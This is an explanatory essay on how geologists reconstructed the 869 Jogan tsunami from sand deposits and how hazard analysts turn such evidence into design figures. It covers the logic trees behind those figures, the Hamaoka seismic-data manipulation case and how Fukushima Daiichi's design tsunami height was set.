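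The peat also contains diatoms, microscopic algae with glassy shells that survive for thousands of years. Some species live in fresh water, others in brackish or salt water. If the peat above a sand layer holds species that tolerate more salt than those below it, the ground probably sank during the earthquake and let the sea in. Okamura's group inferred such sinking in northern Fukushima for the Jogan earthquake and the one before it. Sinking helps distinguish tsunami sand from storm sand because storms don't lower the land, while a large slip on the plate boundary can if it extends deep enough beneath the coast.

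Finally, the researchers had to locate the shoreline of 869, because both plains have grown seaward since then. The shore was about 1 km inland of today's at Sendai and 1 to 1.5 km inland at Ishinomaki. Measured from the old shore, the sand extends about 3 km inland at Ishinomaki and between 1 and 4 km at Sendai, depending on the survey line and the study.

### Matching earthquakes to the map

Satake and colleagues then tried to find an earthquake that would flood the ground where the sand lay. They assumed a fault with a given length, width, depth and slip, and calculated how the seabed would rise and fall. They gave the sea surface the same initial shape and used shallow-water equations to calculate how the wave would travel to the coast. The grid spacing narrowed from about 2 km in the open ocean to 25 m on land. They removed the airport and other modern works from the land surface, moved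 the coastline back, and put 2.5-metre beach ridges along it. Then they compared how far inland the simulated water reached with the position of the furthest sand on eight survey lines.

| Assumed earthquake | Length × width | Slip | Magnitude | Distance the water reached, as a share of the distance to the furthest sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault under Sendai Bay | 40 × 20 km | 5 m | 7.3 | 12% |
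| Fault seaward of the trench, as in 1933 | 200 × 50 km | 5 m | 8.1 | 1% |
| Slip close to the trench, as in 1896 | 200 × 50 km | 5 m | 8.1 | 24% |
| Plate boundary, narrow | 200 × 50 km | 5 m | 8.1 | 51–58% |
| Plate boundary, wide | 200 × 100 km | 5 m | 8.3 | 77–78% |
| Plate boundary, short, with large slip | 100 × 100 km | 10 m | 8.3 | 99% |
| Plate boundary, wide, with larger slip | 200 × 100 km | 7 m | 8.4 | 99% |

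The last two rows fit equally well, so the sand in the two plains could not determine the length of the fault. The answer came from Ukedo, on the Fukushima coast about 50 km south of the Sendai Plain, where a team from Tohoku University found Jogan sand about 1.5 km inland. In *Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami in Ishinomaki and Sendai*, Namegaya, Satake and Yamaki (2010) showed that water from the 100-km fault stopped 0.9 km inland there. Moving the fault south flooded Ukedo but left part of the Ishinomaki sand dry. Only the tsunami from a 200-km fault reached the sand in all three places. The flowing light described in the chronicle also implies an earthquake at night, when the tide may have been up to 50 cm higher, but the shorter faults still did not fit when they raised the sea by that much.

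The magnitude is calculated from the seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the fault's area and slip. With a stiffness of 4 × 10¹⁰ pascals, an area of 2 × 10¹⁰ square metres and 7 m of slip, the moment is 5.6 × 10²¹ newton-metres. Taking the logarithm to base 10, subtracting 9.1 and dividing by 1.5 gives a magnitude of 8.4.

Authorities had been preparing for a much smaller earthquake off Miyagi, the prefecture around Sendai. Earthquakes of roughly magnitude 7.5 recur there about every 37 years, and the government put the chance of another within 30 years at 99%. The 1978 earthquake raised a tsunami of only about half a metre on the Sendai Plain. Yet the cores showed that the plain had also had floods as large as the one in 869, about every 500 years according to Okamura and every 450 to 800 years according to Shishikura and colleagues. In March 2011 the government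 had not finished evaluating these results, and TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had not raised its defences in response to them.

### What 2011 showed about the method

The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 to 9.1 and broke about 500 km of the plate boundary. The reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami was accurate enough to warn of the flooding on the Sendai and Ishinomaki plains. The 2011 tsunami reached roughly the same line on the Sendai Plain as the simulated Jogan tsunami. The Geological Survey of Japan's *Scrutinizing Past Great Earthquakes and Tsunamis* (2021) notes that most of the land flooded in Sendai and Ishinomaki in 2011 overlaps with the area estimated for 869.

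It was a much poorer estimate of the earthquake. Sugawara and colleagues calculate that a magnitude of 8.4 corresponds to only 10 to 13% of the energy of the 2011 earthquake. One reason, visible in the fields within weeks, was that the tsunami had left very little sand near the limit of the flood. Goto, Chague-Goff and colleagues (2011), in *New insights of tsunami hazard from the 2011 Tohoku-Oki event*, found that water had gone up to 4.5 km inland, but sand more than half a centimetre thick stopped at 2.8 km, or 62% of the way. Beyond that point the deposit was mud with a high salt content. The wider survey included more than 300 pits, and near the limit of the flood Goto (2011), in *Geological survey results at Sendai Plain, Japan after the 2011 Tohoku-oki tsunami*, found less than a millimetre of sand under the mud. Nobody would be likely to recognise such a thin layer after a thousand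 years, if it survived at all.

A simulation that floods the land only as far as the mapped sand therefore underestimates the tsunami. According to Okamura, the 2011 flood reached 1 to 2 km beyond its sand. No single correction factor applies, because sand from other modern tsunamis has reached anywhere from about half the flooded distance to nearly all of it. For 869, Sugawara and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of 85%, based on the force needed to erode the old soil. Allowing for this and for the movement of the coastline, they concluded that the Jogan flood went 70 to 88% as far inland as the 2011 flood.

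Namegaya and Satake (2014), in *Reexamination of the A.D. 869 Jogan earthquake size from tsunami deposit distribution*, simulated the 2011 tsunami and found that the water was about 1 m deep and moving at 0.6 m per second at the furthest sand it left. They then looked for Jogan earthquakes that would produce similar flow at the edge of the Jogan sand, a better criterion than requiring only that the water reach it. This raised the minimum magnitude to 8.6, with a rupture at least 200 km long. Kusumoto (2018), in the thesis *Reexamination of Great Earthquakes along the Japan Trench Based on Geological Analysis*, simulated how the water picked up and dropped the sand, and put Jogan in the magnitude 9 class, slightly smaller than 2011.

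Both studies came after the 2011 disaster and used it to calibrate their methods, so neither proves that researchers could have estimated magnitude 9 beforehand. They do show that estimates from the same tsunami's deposits can differ by a factor of about eight in energy, depending on assumptions about the water beyond the edge of the sand.

Namegaya and colleagues stated in 2010 that the water reached at least as far as the sand, and asked for surveys further north and south to find the ends of the fault. Okamura defends publishing a minimum, arguing that a larger figure without clear evidence would have been ignored. That is probably true, but an engineer calculating a design height has to enter a single magnitude, and can easily use 8.4 and forget that it is a minimum.

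### Sand that misleads and sand that is missing

Estimates of how often tsunamis strike depend on correctly identifying the sand layers they leave, because storms and river floods also deposit sand on low ground. On the coast around Sendai, river floods are more common than storm surges, so surveyors look for continuous sheets of sand far from both the beach and the rivers. Chemical traces of sea water and diatoms also help, although a wave that crosses a marsh picks up freshwater and brackish species. Before 2011, no single test was decisive. Between 2008 and 2010, Satake's group downgraded some of its Jogan deposits from assured to possible and dropped others.

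Kusumoto's cores from Idagawa, a lowland in northern Fukushima, contain seven sandy layers from the past 3,800 years. The thesis attributes five to tsunamis and two to storms. Each storm layer formed less than 200 years after a tsunami, probably because the tsunami had flattened the dune that kept ordinary storms out. Counting all seven layers as tsunamis would shorten the average interval between tsunamis from about 760 years, which is within Kusumoto's range of 560 to 950, to about 540.

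The opposite error is to miss a tsunami that did happen. Teams surveyed 30 areas along the coast. Before 2011 they had found the Jogan layer in all 13 of the areas where they looked between Ishinomaki and Namie, the town that includes Ukedo, but not in 14 others, mostly further north and south. Five of these had no sand of the right age. In others, later disturbance had mixed the ground, or no sediment from that period survived. The northern coast is steep and rocky, and its few patches of flat land lie beside rivers and under towns. Most of the survey teams rightly did not conclude that the tsunami had missed those places. But the simulations could use only the sand that teams had found, so the gaps in the survey helped keep the model fault short. After 2011, researchers reported possible Jogan deposits at two of the northern sites.

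Sediment layers can also be hard to date. Shishikura and colleagues found one layer above the Jogan sand at Ishinomaki. Radiocarbon placed it in the 14th or 15th century, but they thought it might come from the documented tsunami of 1611. In 2015 Sawai and colleagues attributed a sand layer near Sendai to a tsunami in 1454. By 2011 the coast had gone 400 years without a comparable flood if the 1611 date is right, or 557 years if the 1454 date is. Radiocarbon also cannot separate two tsunamis a few decades apart, and a single layer may contain sand from both.

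### Turning a few layers into a rate

Suppose that cores at some site contain four tsunami layers from the last 2,000 years, an invented count but one typical of a good site. The mean interval is 500 years, but how reliable is that figure?

The simplest assumption is that tsunamis arrive independently at a constant average rate. If we expect *m* of them in a period, the chance of exactly *k* is then e^(−*m*)*m*ᵏ/*k*! (the Poisson distribution). We take the highest plausible rate to be the one that gives a 5% chance of four or fewer tsunamis in 2,000 years, which is 9.15 per 2,000 years, or one every 220 years. The lowest plausible rate gives a 5% chance of four or more tsunamis in that time, which is 1.37 per 2,000 years, or one every 1,460 years. The 90% range for the mean interval is therefore about 220 to 1,460 years.

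For a plant that operates for 40 years, the chance of at least one such tsunami is 1 − e^(−40/500), or 7.7%. The two ends of the range give 17% and 2.7%. Counting errors change the estimate less. If one of the four layers came from a storm, the best estimate falls to 5.8%. If the ground preserved traces of only two out of every three tsunamis, so that six actually occurred, it rises to 11%. Four layers are too few to give a precise rate, but they are enough to rule out one as low as 1 in 10,000 a year, because even the longest interval in the range makes the event about seven times more frequent than that.

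The constant rate is an assumption. Plates move steadily and strain builds up between earthquakes, so the chance of another should grow with time. If the intervals at our site followed a bell curve with a mean of 500 years and a standard deviation of 150, the chance of a tsunami in the next 40 years would be about 0.4% if 100 years had passed since the last one, and about 30% if 600 years had passed. Shishikura and colleagues used this reasoning to conclude that the danger around Sendai had been high just before 2011.

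But four layers are too few to establish whether the intervals are that regular. At Ishinomaki, if the uppermost layer dates from 1454, the gaps between successive layers are roughly 750, 1,100 and 585 years, and the gap from the last layer to 2011 is 557 years. Off Kamchatka in Russia, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck in July 2025 on much the same stretch of plate boundary as the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 1952, a gap of 73 years and far shorter than most people would have expected. An owner who assumes that a recent disaster makes another unlikely soon is relying on a regularity that the evidence doesn't establish.

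### Cascadia and Hokkaido

The Cascadia subduction zone, which runs along the Pacific coast from northern California to Vancouver Island, has produced no great earthquake since written records began there, and some geologists once thought it could not. In 1987 Brian Atwater described marsh soils along the Washington coast that had dropped suddenly and been buried by tidal mud, some with a sheet of sand on top of the soil. Tree rings from dead cedars still standing in some of those marshes show that the trees died between the growing seasons of 1699 and 1700.

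The exact date came from Japan, where officials had recorded a tsunami in January 1700 that no local earthquake had preceded. In 1996 Kenji Satake and colleagues worked backwards from its arrival times to place the earthquake at about nine in the evening of 26 January, Pacific coast time, and estimated its magnitude at near 9. Few events have left traces in the ground, tree rings that show the season and written records of the hour. Having all three for this earthquake is a strong reason to trust the method in places where only the sand survives.

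Sediment on the deep-sea floor extends Cascadia's record much further back. Strong shaking sets off underwater landslides, which leave layers called turbidites. Chris Goldfinger and colleagues count 19 that they trace along the whole length of the zone over about 10,000 years, a mean interval of about 530 years. The same calculation as above gives a 90% range of 360 to 800 years, much narrower than the range from four layers. Critics, including Atwater, question whether layers in distant channels can be matched so confidently and whether every layer records an earthquake. In 2025 Goldfinger and colleagues argued that some Cascadia earthquakes and ruptures of the northern San Andreas fault came within hours of each other. If so, planners who treat the two as separate disasters may be underestimating what could happen in one day.

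On Hokkaido, sand from the undocumented 17th-century tsunami lies further inland than the water reached in any tsunami in the island's written history. In simulations, an earthquake of about magnitude 8.5 on a 300 km fault spanning several segments of the plate boundary could flood the area where the sand lay. After 2011, models that allowed large slip near the trench raised the estimated magnitude to 8.8, much as the estimate for Jogan was revised upward. In 2017 the Japanese government put the chance of another such earthquake within 30 years at 7 to 40%, a wide range that reflects how few dated layers there are.

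### Rivers and balanced rocks

Floods leave a record in rocky canyons. Where a flooding river backs up into a side valley or a cave, the water slows and drops fine sand and silt, forming a slackwater deposit. The water must have risen at least as high as the top of the deposit. Because canyon walls hardly change over a few thousand years, hydrologists can convert that height into a minimum flow. Near Moab in Utah, Greenbaum and colleagues identified 44 floods of the Colorado River over about 2,000 years. The largest rivalled the "probable maximum flood" that engineers had calculated for the site.

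Such a record can settle questions that gauge readings cannot. In the imaginary harbour of the previous section, 60 years of readings could not distinguish between four shapes for the curve of extremes. Suppose that a sheltered ledge 6 m above the sea holds two layers of storm sediment from the last 2,000 years. With a shape of −0.1, the sea could never have reached the ledge. With a shape of 0, we would expect 0.09 such storms in that time, and the chance of two or more is 0.4%. With 0.2, we would expect about eight, and the chance of two or fewer is 1%. Only 0.1, with two expected, fits well. The two layers would therefore distinguish between these shapes better than several centuries of tide-gauge readings, provided that storms laid them down, that none is missing, and that the sea level has been properly corrected for.

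Deposits can show the minimum size of a past event, while some standing rocks limit how strong past shaking could have been. In parts of the western United States, weathering has left boulders on narrow pedestals, and a strong enough earthquake would knock them over. The shaking needed depends mainly on the rock's shape. If the line from its edge of contact to its centre of mass leans 15 degrees from the vertical, a steady sideways acceleration of 0.27 times gravity will topple it. Earthquake shaking reverses direction quickly, so its peak acceleration has to be somewhat higher. Researchers estimate how long the rock has been standing from beryllium-10, which cosmic rays produce in exposed stone.

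A balanced rock that has stood for 20,000 years can be used to test estimates of local shaking. If motion strong enough to topple it came once in 2,000 years on average, its chance of surviving would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. At once in 10,000 years, the chance would be 14%. The main weakness is selection, because nobody counts the rocks that fell, and a lone survivor among thousands may have been lucky. Near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, Anna Rood and colleagues (2020) used several balanced rocks to reject models that predicted too much shaking. This lowered the estimated motion with an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000 by 27% and narrowed the spread between high and low estimates by about half.

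## Turning earthquake science into one design number

Researchers learn about past earthquakes from sand layers, chronicles and seismometers, but an engineer designing a sea wall or pump supports needs a single figure, such as a wave height or a peak acceleration. Specialists derive that figure in one of two ways. In the deterministic method, they use a bounding scenario, the worst earthquake they consider credible. In the probabilistic method, they add up the contributions of every earthquake that could affect the site and find the level with a chosen annual exceedance probability. Either way, they must decide how large an earthquake each fault can produce.

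### The worst credible earthquake

In a deterministic analysis, the analyst lists the faults that matter for the site, assigns each one the largest earthquake that seems credible, places it as close to the site as the geology allows, and calculates the resulting shaking or tsunami. The analyst usually repeats this with varied assumptions, and the largest result becomes the design basis. Japanese civil engineers used this approach in their standard tsunami method of 2002.

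Chubu Electric's slides on the design shaking for Hamaoka, its nuclear plant on the Pacific coast south-west of Tokyo, list a magnitude 9.0 earthquake on the plate boundary, earthquakes of magnitude 7.4 and 7.2 on two inland faults, and two earthquakes inside the descending plate, of magnitude 7.0 and 7.4. Varying the assumptions about these sources produced 225 cases. In Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所 基準地震動の策定について* (2023), a presentation to the regulator, the annual exceedance probability appears only in the last step, after the company has settled the design shaking.

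This method lets anyone see which earthquake the designers had in mind, but it gives no weight to any earthquake the analyst considers not quite credible.

### Adding up every source

The engineer Allin Cornell set out the probabilistic route in 1968, and the field grew in the 1970s out of concern about the nuclear plants planned for California, as Synolakis and Kânoğlu recount. For a wave height *h*, the calculation is

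λ(*h*) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫ Pr(wave > *h* | *m*, *r*) *f*ᵢ(*m*, *r*) d*m* d*r*

Here νᵢ is the number of earthquakes a year on fault *i*, and *f*ᵢ describes how they are spread over magnitudes *m* and distances *r*. The probability inside the integral is the chance that such an earthquake sends a wave higher than *h* to the site. Repeating the sum for many heights gives a hazard curve, a graph of annual exceedance probability against wave height.

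The rates of large earthquakes usually come from the rates of smaller ones. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that the number *N* of earthquakes a year of magnitude *M* or more follows

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

with *b* close to 1 in most regions. With *b* = 1, each step of one magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. If magnitude 7.5 or more occurs every 10 years on some plate boundary, magnitude 9 or more should occur every 10 × 10^1.5 years, or about every 316 years.

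The table applies those rates to an imaginary plant on that coast. The chances in the last two columns are invented.

| Magnitude | Earthquakes a year | Chance that the wave passes 6 m | Chance that the wave passes 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 8 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 8.5 | 0.022 | 1% | 0 |
| 8.5 to 9 | 0.0068 | 10% | 1% |
| 9 or more | 0.0032 | 60% | 30% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a wave above 6 m every 360 years on average, and one above 10 m every 980 years. Magnitude 9 earthquakes account for over 90% of the rate of waves above 10 m, although nobody may ever have recorded such an earthquake there. Even if one occurs every 316 years on average, a 400-year record has a 28% chance of containing none.

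Now suppose the analyst decides that this boundary cannot produce a magnitude 9 and ends the line at a maximum magnitude.

| Assumed maximum magnitude | Wave above 6 m | Wave above 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 in 360 a year | 1 in 980 a year |
| 9.0 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 8.5 | 1 in 4,600 | never |

All three rows use the same record of smaller earthquakes. If a design must withstand the 1-in-10,000-year wave, it needs protection well above 10 m under the uncapped line, but a 10 m wall is more than enough if magnitude is capped at 8.5.

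### Chance and lack of knowledge

Magnitude 8.7 earthquakes differ in where the slip concentrates and in whether the tsunami arrives at high tide. Specialists call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. More research does little to reduce it, and the percentages in the first table account for it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the fault can produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. Better evidence would settle that question.

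Analysts handle epistemic uncertainty with a logic tree. Each open question is a fork, each possible answer is a branch, and experts give the branches at each fork weights that add up to one. Analysts calculate a hazard curve for every path through the tree, then report the average curve, the median or some other percentile.

Suppose experts give 60% weight to a magnitude cap of 8.5, 30% to a cap of 9 and 10% to no cap. The average rate of waves above 10 m is then about 1 in 8,200 a year, and the uncapped branch accounts for 83% of it. The median rate is zero, because most of the weight is on the 8.5 cap, under which such a wave never happens. If the experts move half of the uncapped branch's weight to the lowest cap, the average falls to 1 in 14,000. A shift of five percentage points in expert opinion can therefore move a 10 m wave from inside a 1-in-10,000 design basis to outside it.

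These weights come from expert judgement. To set them for its probabilistic tsunami method, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) polled 39 specialists in fiscal 2008, according to its *ロジックツリーの重みのアンケート結果(平成20年度)* (2014). Thirty-four replied, but each question got only 10 to 28 answers. On nearly all questions, the organisers counted seismologists' weights four times. They then converted the totals into steps of 0.05 with the D'Hondt method, which is used to allocate seats in many parliaments, because it meant they didn't have to decide how to round.

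The D'Hondt method tends to give very small parties no seats. If 66% of the votes in the example went to a cap of 8.5, 30% to a cap of 9 and 4% to no cap, the uncapped branch would get no weight, and the average rate of waves above 10 m would fall from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 49,000. Dropping a minority view does little harm when the branches lead to similar answers, but here the minority branch supplied two-thirds of the hazard.

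### Why seismologists set caps, and what 2004 did to them

Some cap is necessary because an uncapped line gives a rate even for magnitude 11, which would need a fault longer than any on Earth. But seismologists set the caps too low, for three main reasons.

The first was segmentation. Seismologists divided plate boundaries into sections according to where past earthquakes had stopped, and assumed that future ones would stop there too. Official Japanese estimates published in 2009 gave an 80 to 90% chance over 30 years of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.7 near where the 2011 earthquake began. The estimate was for one section breaking alone, but in 2011 several broke together.

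David Schwartz and Kevin Coppersmith gave a second reason in 1984. Trenches across faults in Utah and California showed that the ground at a given spot had slipped by similar amounts in successive earthquakes. They proposed that each fault or fault segment tends to produce "characteristic" earthquakes of about the same size, close to the largest it can produce. On that view, a few centuries of magnitude 7.5 earthquakes in one place are evidence that the maximum there is about 7.5.

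The third reason was a correlation that Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori published in 1980. The largest known earthquakes had struck where a young plate, still warm and buoyant, dives quickly, as off Chile. Places where the plate was old or slow had only smaller earthquakes on record. Their fitted relation gives a maximum magnitude of around 8 for the Japan Trench, where the plate is about 130 million years old.

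On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 or more broke some 1,300 km of plate boundary from Sumatra to the Andaman Islands. The plates converge slowly there, and the correlation had given no reason to expect an earthquake that large. The tsunami killed over 220,000 people. Seth Stein and Emile Okal reported in 2007 that the correlation largely disappeared when they added this earthquake and corrected the older data. Synolakis and Kânoğlu recall an argument from the following years that no unrecognised plate-boundary fault should ever surprise the world again.

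Robert McCaffrey offered an explanation for the correlation in *Geology* in 2008. Magnitude 9 earthquakes recur on a given boundary only every few centuries or more, while good records cover about one century. Fast boundaries build up strain sooner, so they are more likely to have had their magnitude 9 within the record. If 20 boundaries each produced one every 800 years, we would expect two or three of them to have one in a given century, and the other 17 or 18 would look safe. McCaffrey concluded that the record gives no grounds for ruling out magnitude 9 on any subduction zone. This doesn't mean that every zone can produce one, but a hazard analyst who sets the maximum below 9 needs positive evidence for doing so.

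Plate motion provides a check on the maximum magnitude that doesn't depend on the earthquake record. Take a boundary 500 km long and 200 km wide, with plates converging at 8 cm a year, roughly the rate off north-eastern Japan. With the same rock stiffness as in the Jogan calculation, that motion builds up 3.2 × 10²⁰ newton-metres of seismic moment a year. If earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more occur every ten years and *b* is 1, earthquakes capped at magnitude 8 release only about 36% of that moment. A cap of 9 raises the share to 81%, and a cap of about 9.2 accounts for all of it. An analyst who sets the cap at 8 must therefore assume that nearly two-thirds of the motion happens as slow creep. Before 2011, many seismologists did believe that much of the plate motion off north-eastern Japan was creep.

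Yan Kagan and David Jackson applied the same principle to real subduction zones after the 2011 earthquake. They estimated maximum magnitudes of 9.0 to 9.7 for all of them, and a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan about every 350 years. Their forecasting method predates 2011, but they published these figures in 2013, when the earthquake had already shown that a magnitude 9 was possible there.

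### Do hazard maps fail?

Governments use probabilistic assessments to map the shaking that each place has, say, a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. In 2012 Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu published "Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it" in *Tectonophysics*. They noted that the earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008, in Haiti in 2010 and off north-eastern Japan in 2011 all struck areas that the maps had marked as less dangerous than others. They blamed poor physics, poor assumptions, poor data and some bad luck, and asked map-makers to publish their uncertainties. They also called for testing the maps against later earthquakes and comparing them with a map that shows the same hazard everywhere.

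Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda replied the same year in *Seismological Research Letters* that much of the criticism came from misunderstanding what the maps mean. If a map of 10%-in-50-years shaking is correct, shaking will exceed the mapped level at a tenth of all places within 50 years, so one destructive earthquake in a low-hazard area is compatible with a good map. They also argued that entering too small a maximum magnitude is an error in the input, not in the method.

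The reply is correct about single earthquakes, but it has less force against repeated errors in the same direction, such as the seven or more exceedances of seismic design criteria at Japanese nuclear plants between 2005 and 2011. It is also little help to an engineer, who receives one number and cannot tell whether the method or the input was at fault. In 2016 Edward Brooks, Seth Stein and Bruce Spencer carried out the proposed test on Japan's maps, using 510 years of shaking records. The official maps did worse than a uniform map when judged by how many places had exceeded their mapped level, but better when judged by how closely the mapped shaking matched the strongest observed. This mixed result doesn't fully support either side, but it shows that map-makers can run the test.

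Most of this dispute is about shaking, where an error in the maximum magnitude matters less than it does for tsunamis. Once an earthquake is large, the shaking at a site comes mainly from the nearest part of the fault and increases slowly with magnitude. A tsunami grows with the fault's slip, which roughly triples with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

### The shaking estimates at Hamaoka

Hamaoka stands in the area where the Japanese government expects a great earthquake on the Nankai Trough, the plate boundary off south-western Japan. The plant shut down at the government's request in 2011. Chubu Electric applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), set up after Fukushima, broadly approved the plant's design shaking in September 2023, according to The Japan News (2026).

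For the 225 cases, the company simulated large earthquakes by adding up many small ones. Nobody can know in advance exactly how a fault will break, so the program fills in the fine detail with random numbers, and each run gives a different ground motion. The company told the NRA that it ran each case 20 times, averaged the 20 response spectra (curves of shaking strength against vibration period) and chose the motion whose spectrum was nearest the average as the "representative wave".

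Even as described, the procedure was not cautious, since about half of the simulated motions would shake the plant harder than the representative one. CNIC (2026), a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, calls it crude for a nuclear plant. But Chubu Electric did not follow it. The company's 31 March report to the regulator, *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), describes two other procedures.

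From 2012 at the latest, staff made many batches of 20 waves, for example 100 batches, and chose one batch to present. The company found that they had done this in at least 105 of the 225 cases. From 2018 staff also chose the wave first and then picked 19 others so that it would be the nearest to the average. They put the number of such cases at 80, but by March the company had found documents for only three.

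The change in 2018 came after the regulator, the NRA, told the company in May to include a fault near the site, known as A-17, among its design earthquakes, and to assume that earthquakes could start at a shallower depth than the 8 km it had used. The company moved the depth to 5 km, which meant new and harsher calculations. According to the staff, none of the batches then gave a suitable wave. They loaded every simulated motion into a spreadsheet (2,000 motions for 100 batches) and kept those that fitted under an existing design curve. They picked one of these, then found 19 companions for it. For some plate-boundary cases, they first checked the choice with the engineers responsible for the earthquake design of equipment and buildings. This selection was circular, because the simulations were supposed to show whether the design curve was high enough.

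An invented example shows roughly how much room this leaves. Suppose shaking strength is a single number that typically varies by 20% between runs. The weakest of 100 batches of 20 random motions would average about 11% below the true mean. The weakest 20 of all 2,000 motions would average about 41% below it. The real effect at Hamaoka may have been smaller or larger, and in March the company could not yet say what a proper calculation would have given.

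A committee of outside lawyers finished its investigation in September and found improper practice, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The other 17 had too few records to judge. The committee said that staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart, and that managers had dismissed whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). On 14 September the company announced that it would withdraw both applications and its president and chairman would resign.

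The NRA's secretariat, which had meanwhile inspected the company, reported on 1 July that the fraud had continued after its investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). On 1 December Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported that the secretariat had found a breach of safety rules and put it in the most serious of four grades. Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026), which relays those reports, says a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

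The industry ministry acted sooner. On 6 November it ordered the company to reform. The order also covered a dispute over decommissioning costs and an error in electricity prices. The company's plan of 26 November contains 36 measures, according to 日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026). The company also asked seven former executives to return part of their pay, in one case half of 24 months' pay, and disciplined six employees.

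石井's *原発規制報道 国民の経済的負担からの検証も必要*, a newspaper column, puts some of the blame on the regulator. It says the committee recorded the company's view that the NRA was demanding protection against unrealistically strong shaking. That may have been a reasonable technical opinion, but the review meetings existed to debate exactly that question, and the staff avoided the debate.

### Checking numbers that few people can follow

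The regulator reviewed the estimates of shaking at Hamaoka over eight years of meetings without finding the manipulation. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, told The Japan News that the specialised nature of the work may have made it "a breeding ground for misconduct". The volume of paper also made the review harder. The Unit 4 review material, which the company later searched for similar cases, ran to about 44,000 pages, with some 78,000 pages of supporting documents.

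The reviewers lacked evidence more than expertise. A graph of 20 curves, with one of them close to the average, looks the same whether the batch is the only one or the best of a hundred. Even a brilliant seismologist could not have told the difference without seeing the runs that the company left out. The investigation began after an outside source tipped off the regulator in February 2025, according to Japan Today. In October 2025 the secretariat asked for the original reports by the contractor that had run the simulations. Those reports described the many batches plainly enough for the company's own staff to conclude that they could not explain the batches away. Comparing the reports with what the company had told the NRA required no training in seismology.

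The company's internal checks had the same gap. Quality staff compared the review documents with the supporting evidence to find mistakes, but the few people who chose the waves did not write down their reasons and instructed the contractor in meetings and by email. The company exempted the design shaking from its strictest design controls because it regarded the shaking as a premise of the design rather than part of it. From August 2018, colleagues in the same department repeatedly objected that the documents did not describe what the staff did, but nobody changed the documents.

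Under the new plan, outside experts will audit future calculations, checking that they can reproduce the results and that the choice of wave was sound. Reproducing the results would not have been enough to catch a hand-picked batch, because rerunning it with the same random numbers would have given the same 20 motions. The choice of random numbers also needs a safeguard. If the regulator chose them, or if the company had to register them before the first run and hand over every run afterwards, staff could no longer pick a convenient batch. They could still argue for a smaller fault or a deeper starting point, but they would have to do so in front of the regulator.

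## How the design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was set

Between 1966 and 2009, TEPCO raised the design tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi from 3.1 to 6.1 metres. TEPCO reached each figure by taking the worst event on a list and estimating how high it would raise the sea at the plant. None of the lists it adopted included a large earthquake along the trench off Fukushima, because nobody had a record of one there.

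The heights given here for Fukushima and Onagawa are measured from O.P. (Onahama Peil), a local reference level that engineers use on this coast. It lies 0.74 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.

### A tide gauge and a building site

When TEPCO applied to build the plant, Japan had no clear guideline on tsunamis. The company used 3.122 m, the highest water level that the 1960 Chilean tsunami had produced at Onahama, a port further south on the same coast. The government licensed all six units on that basis between 1966 and 1972, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012). Synolakis and Kânoğlu criticize the precision of this figure, since nobody can estimate a design flood to the nearest millimetre even today.

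A former employee who worked on the construction told TEPCO's investigators that a tsunami from the other side of the Pacific seemed the worst case because it was the largest known on that part of the coast. The employee added that earthquakes south of Sendai were thought to be small, and that the straight Fukushima shoreline would not amplify a wave as the narrow inlets of Sanriku do. The reasoning about the shoreline was sound, but the belief that earthquakes there were small rested on only a few centuries of documents.

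The site was originally a terrace about 30 m high, with crumbly sandstone in its upper part and firm mudstone for the foundations 4 m below the reference level. TEPCO cut the terrace down to 10 m for Units 1 to 4 and to 13 m for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps at 4 m. A 1971 article in a Japanese civil engineering journal explained the choice. The combined cost of levelling the site, digging the foundations and building the access road was lowest with the ground at about 10 m. A lower site also reduced the electricity needed to pump cooling water up from the sea and made it easier to unload equipment at the wharf.

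The planners considered tsunamis, but they used a design height of 3 m. A site at 10 m was already more than three times as high, so nothing in the calculation favoured building higher up the terrace.

### The method of 2002

In 1993 a tsunami devastated the island of Okushiri, off Hokkaido, and the government told utilities to check their plants again. TEPCO searched the literature for past tsunamis, screened them with a simple formula and simulated the larger ones. In 1994 it reported that the Chilean tsunami was still the worst for Fukushima Daiichi, at 3.5 m. Citing a 1990 paper on the Sendai Plain, the report also concluded that the Jogan tsunami of 869 had probably been no larger than the tsunami of 1611, whose calculated height at the plant was lower than the Chilean tsunami's. Officials told TEPCO orally in June 1994 that they accepted the report.

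Until then, engineers had asked only how high past tsunamis would have been at the plant. In 1998 seven government ministries and agencies issued a guide calling on planners to consider the largest earthquake that could be supposed, as well as the largest on record. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) set up a tsunami subcommittee in 1999, partly because there was no standard method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants. After about two years' work, it published a method in February 2002, according to the JSCE's *Present State of Approaches for Ensuring Safety against Tsunami*.

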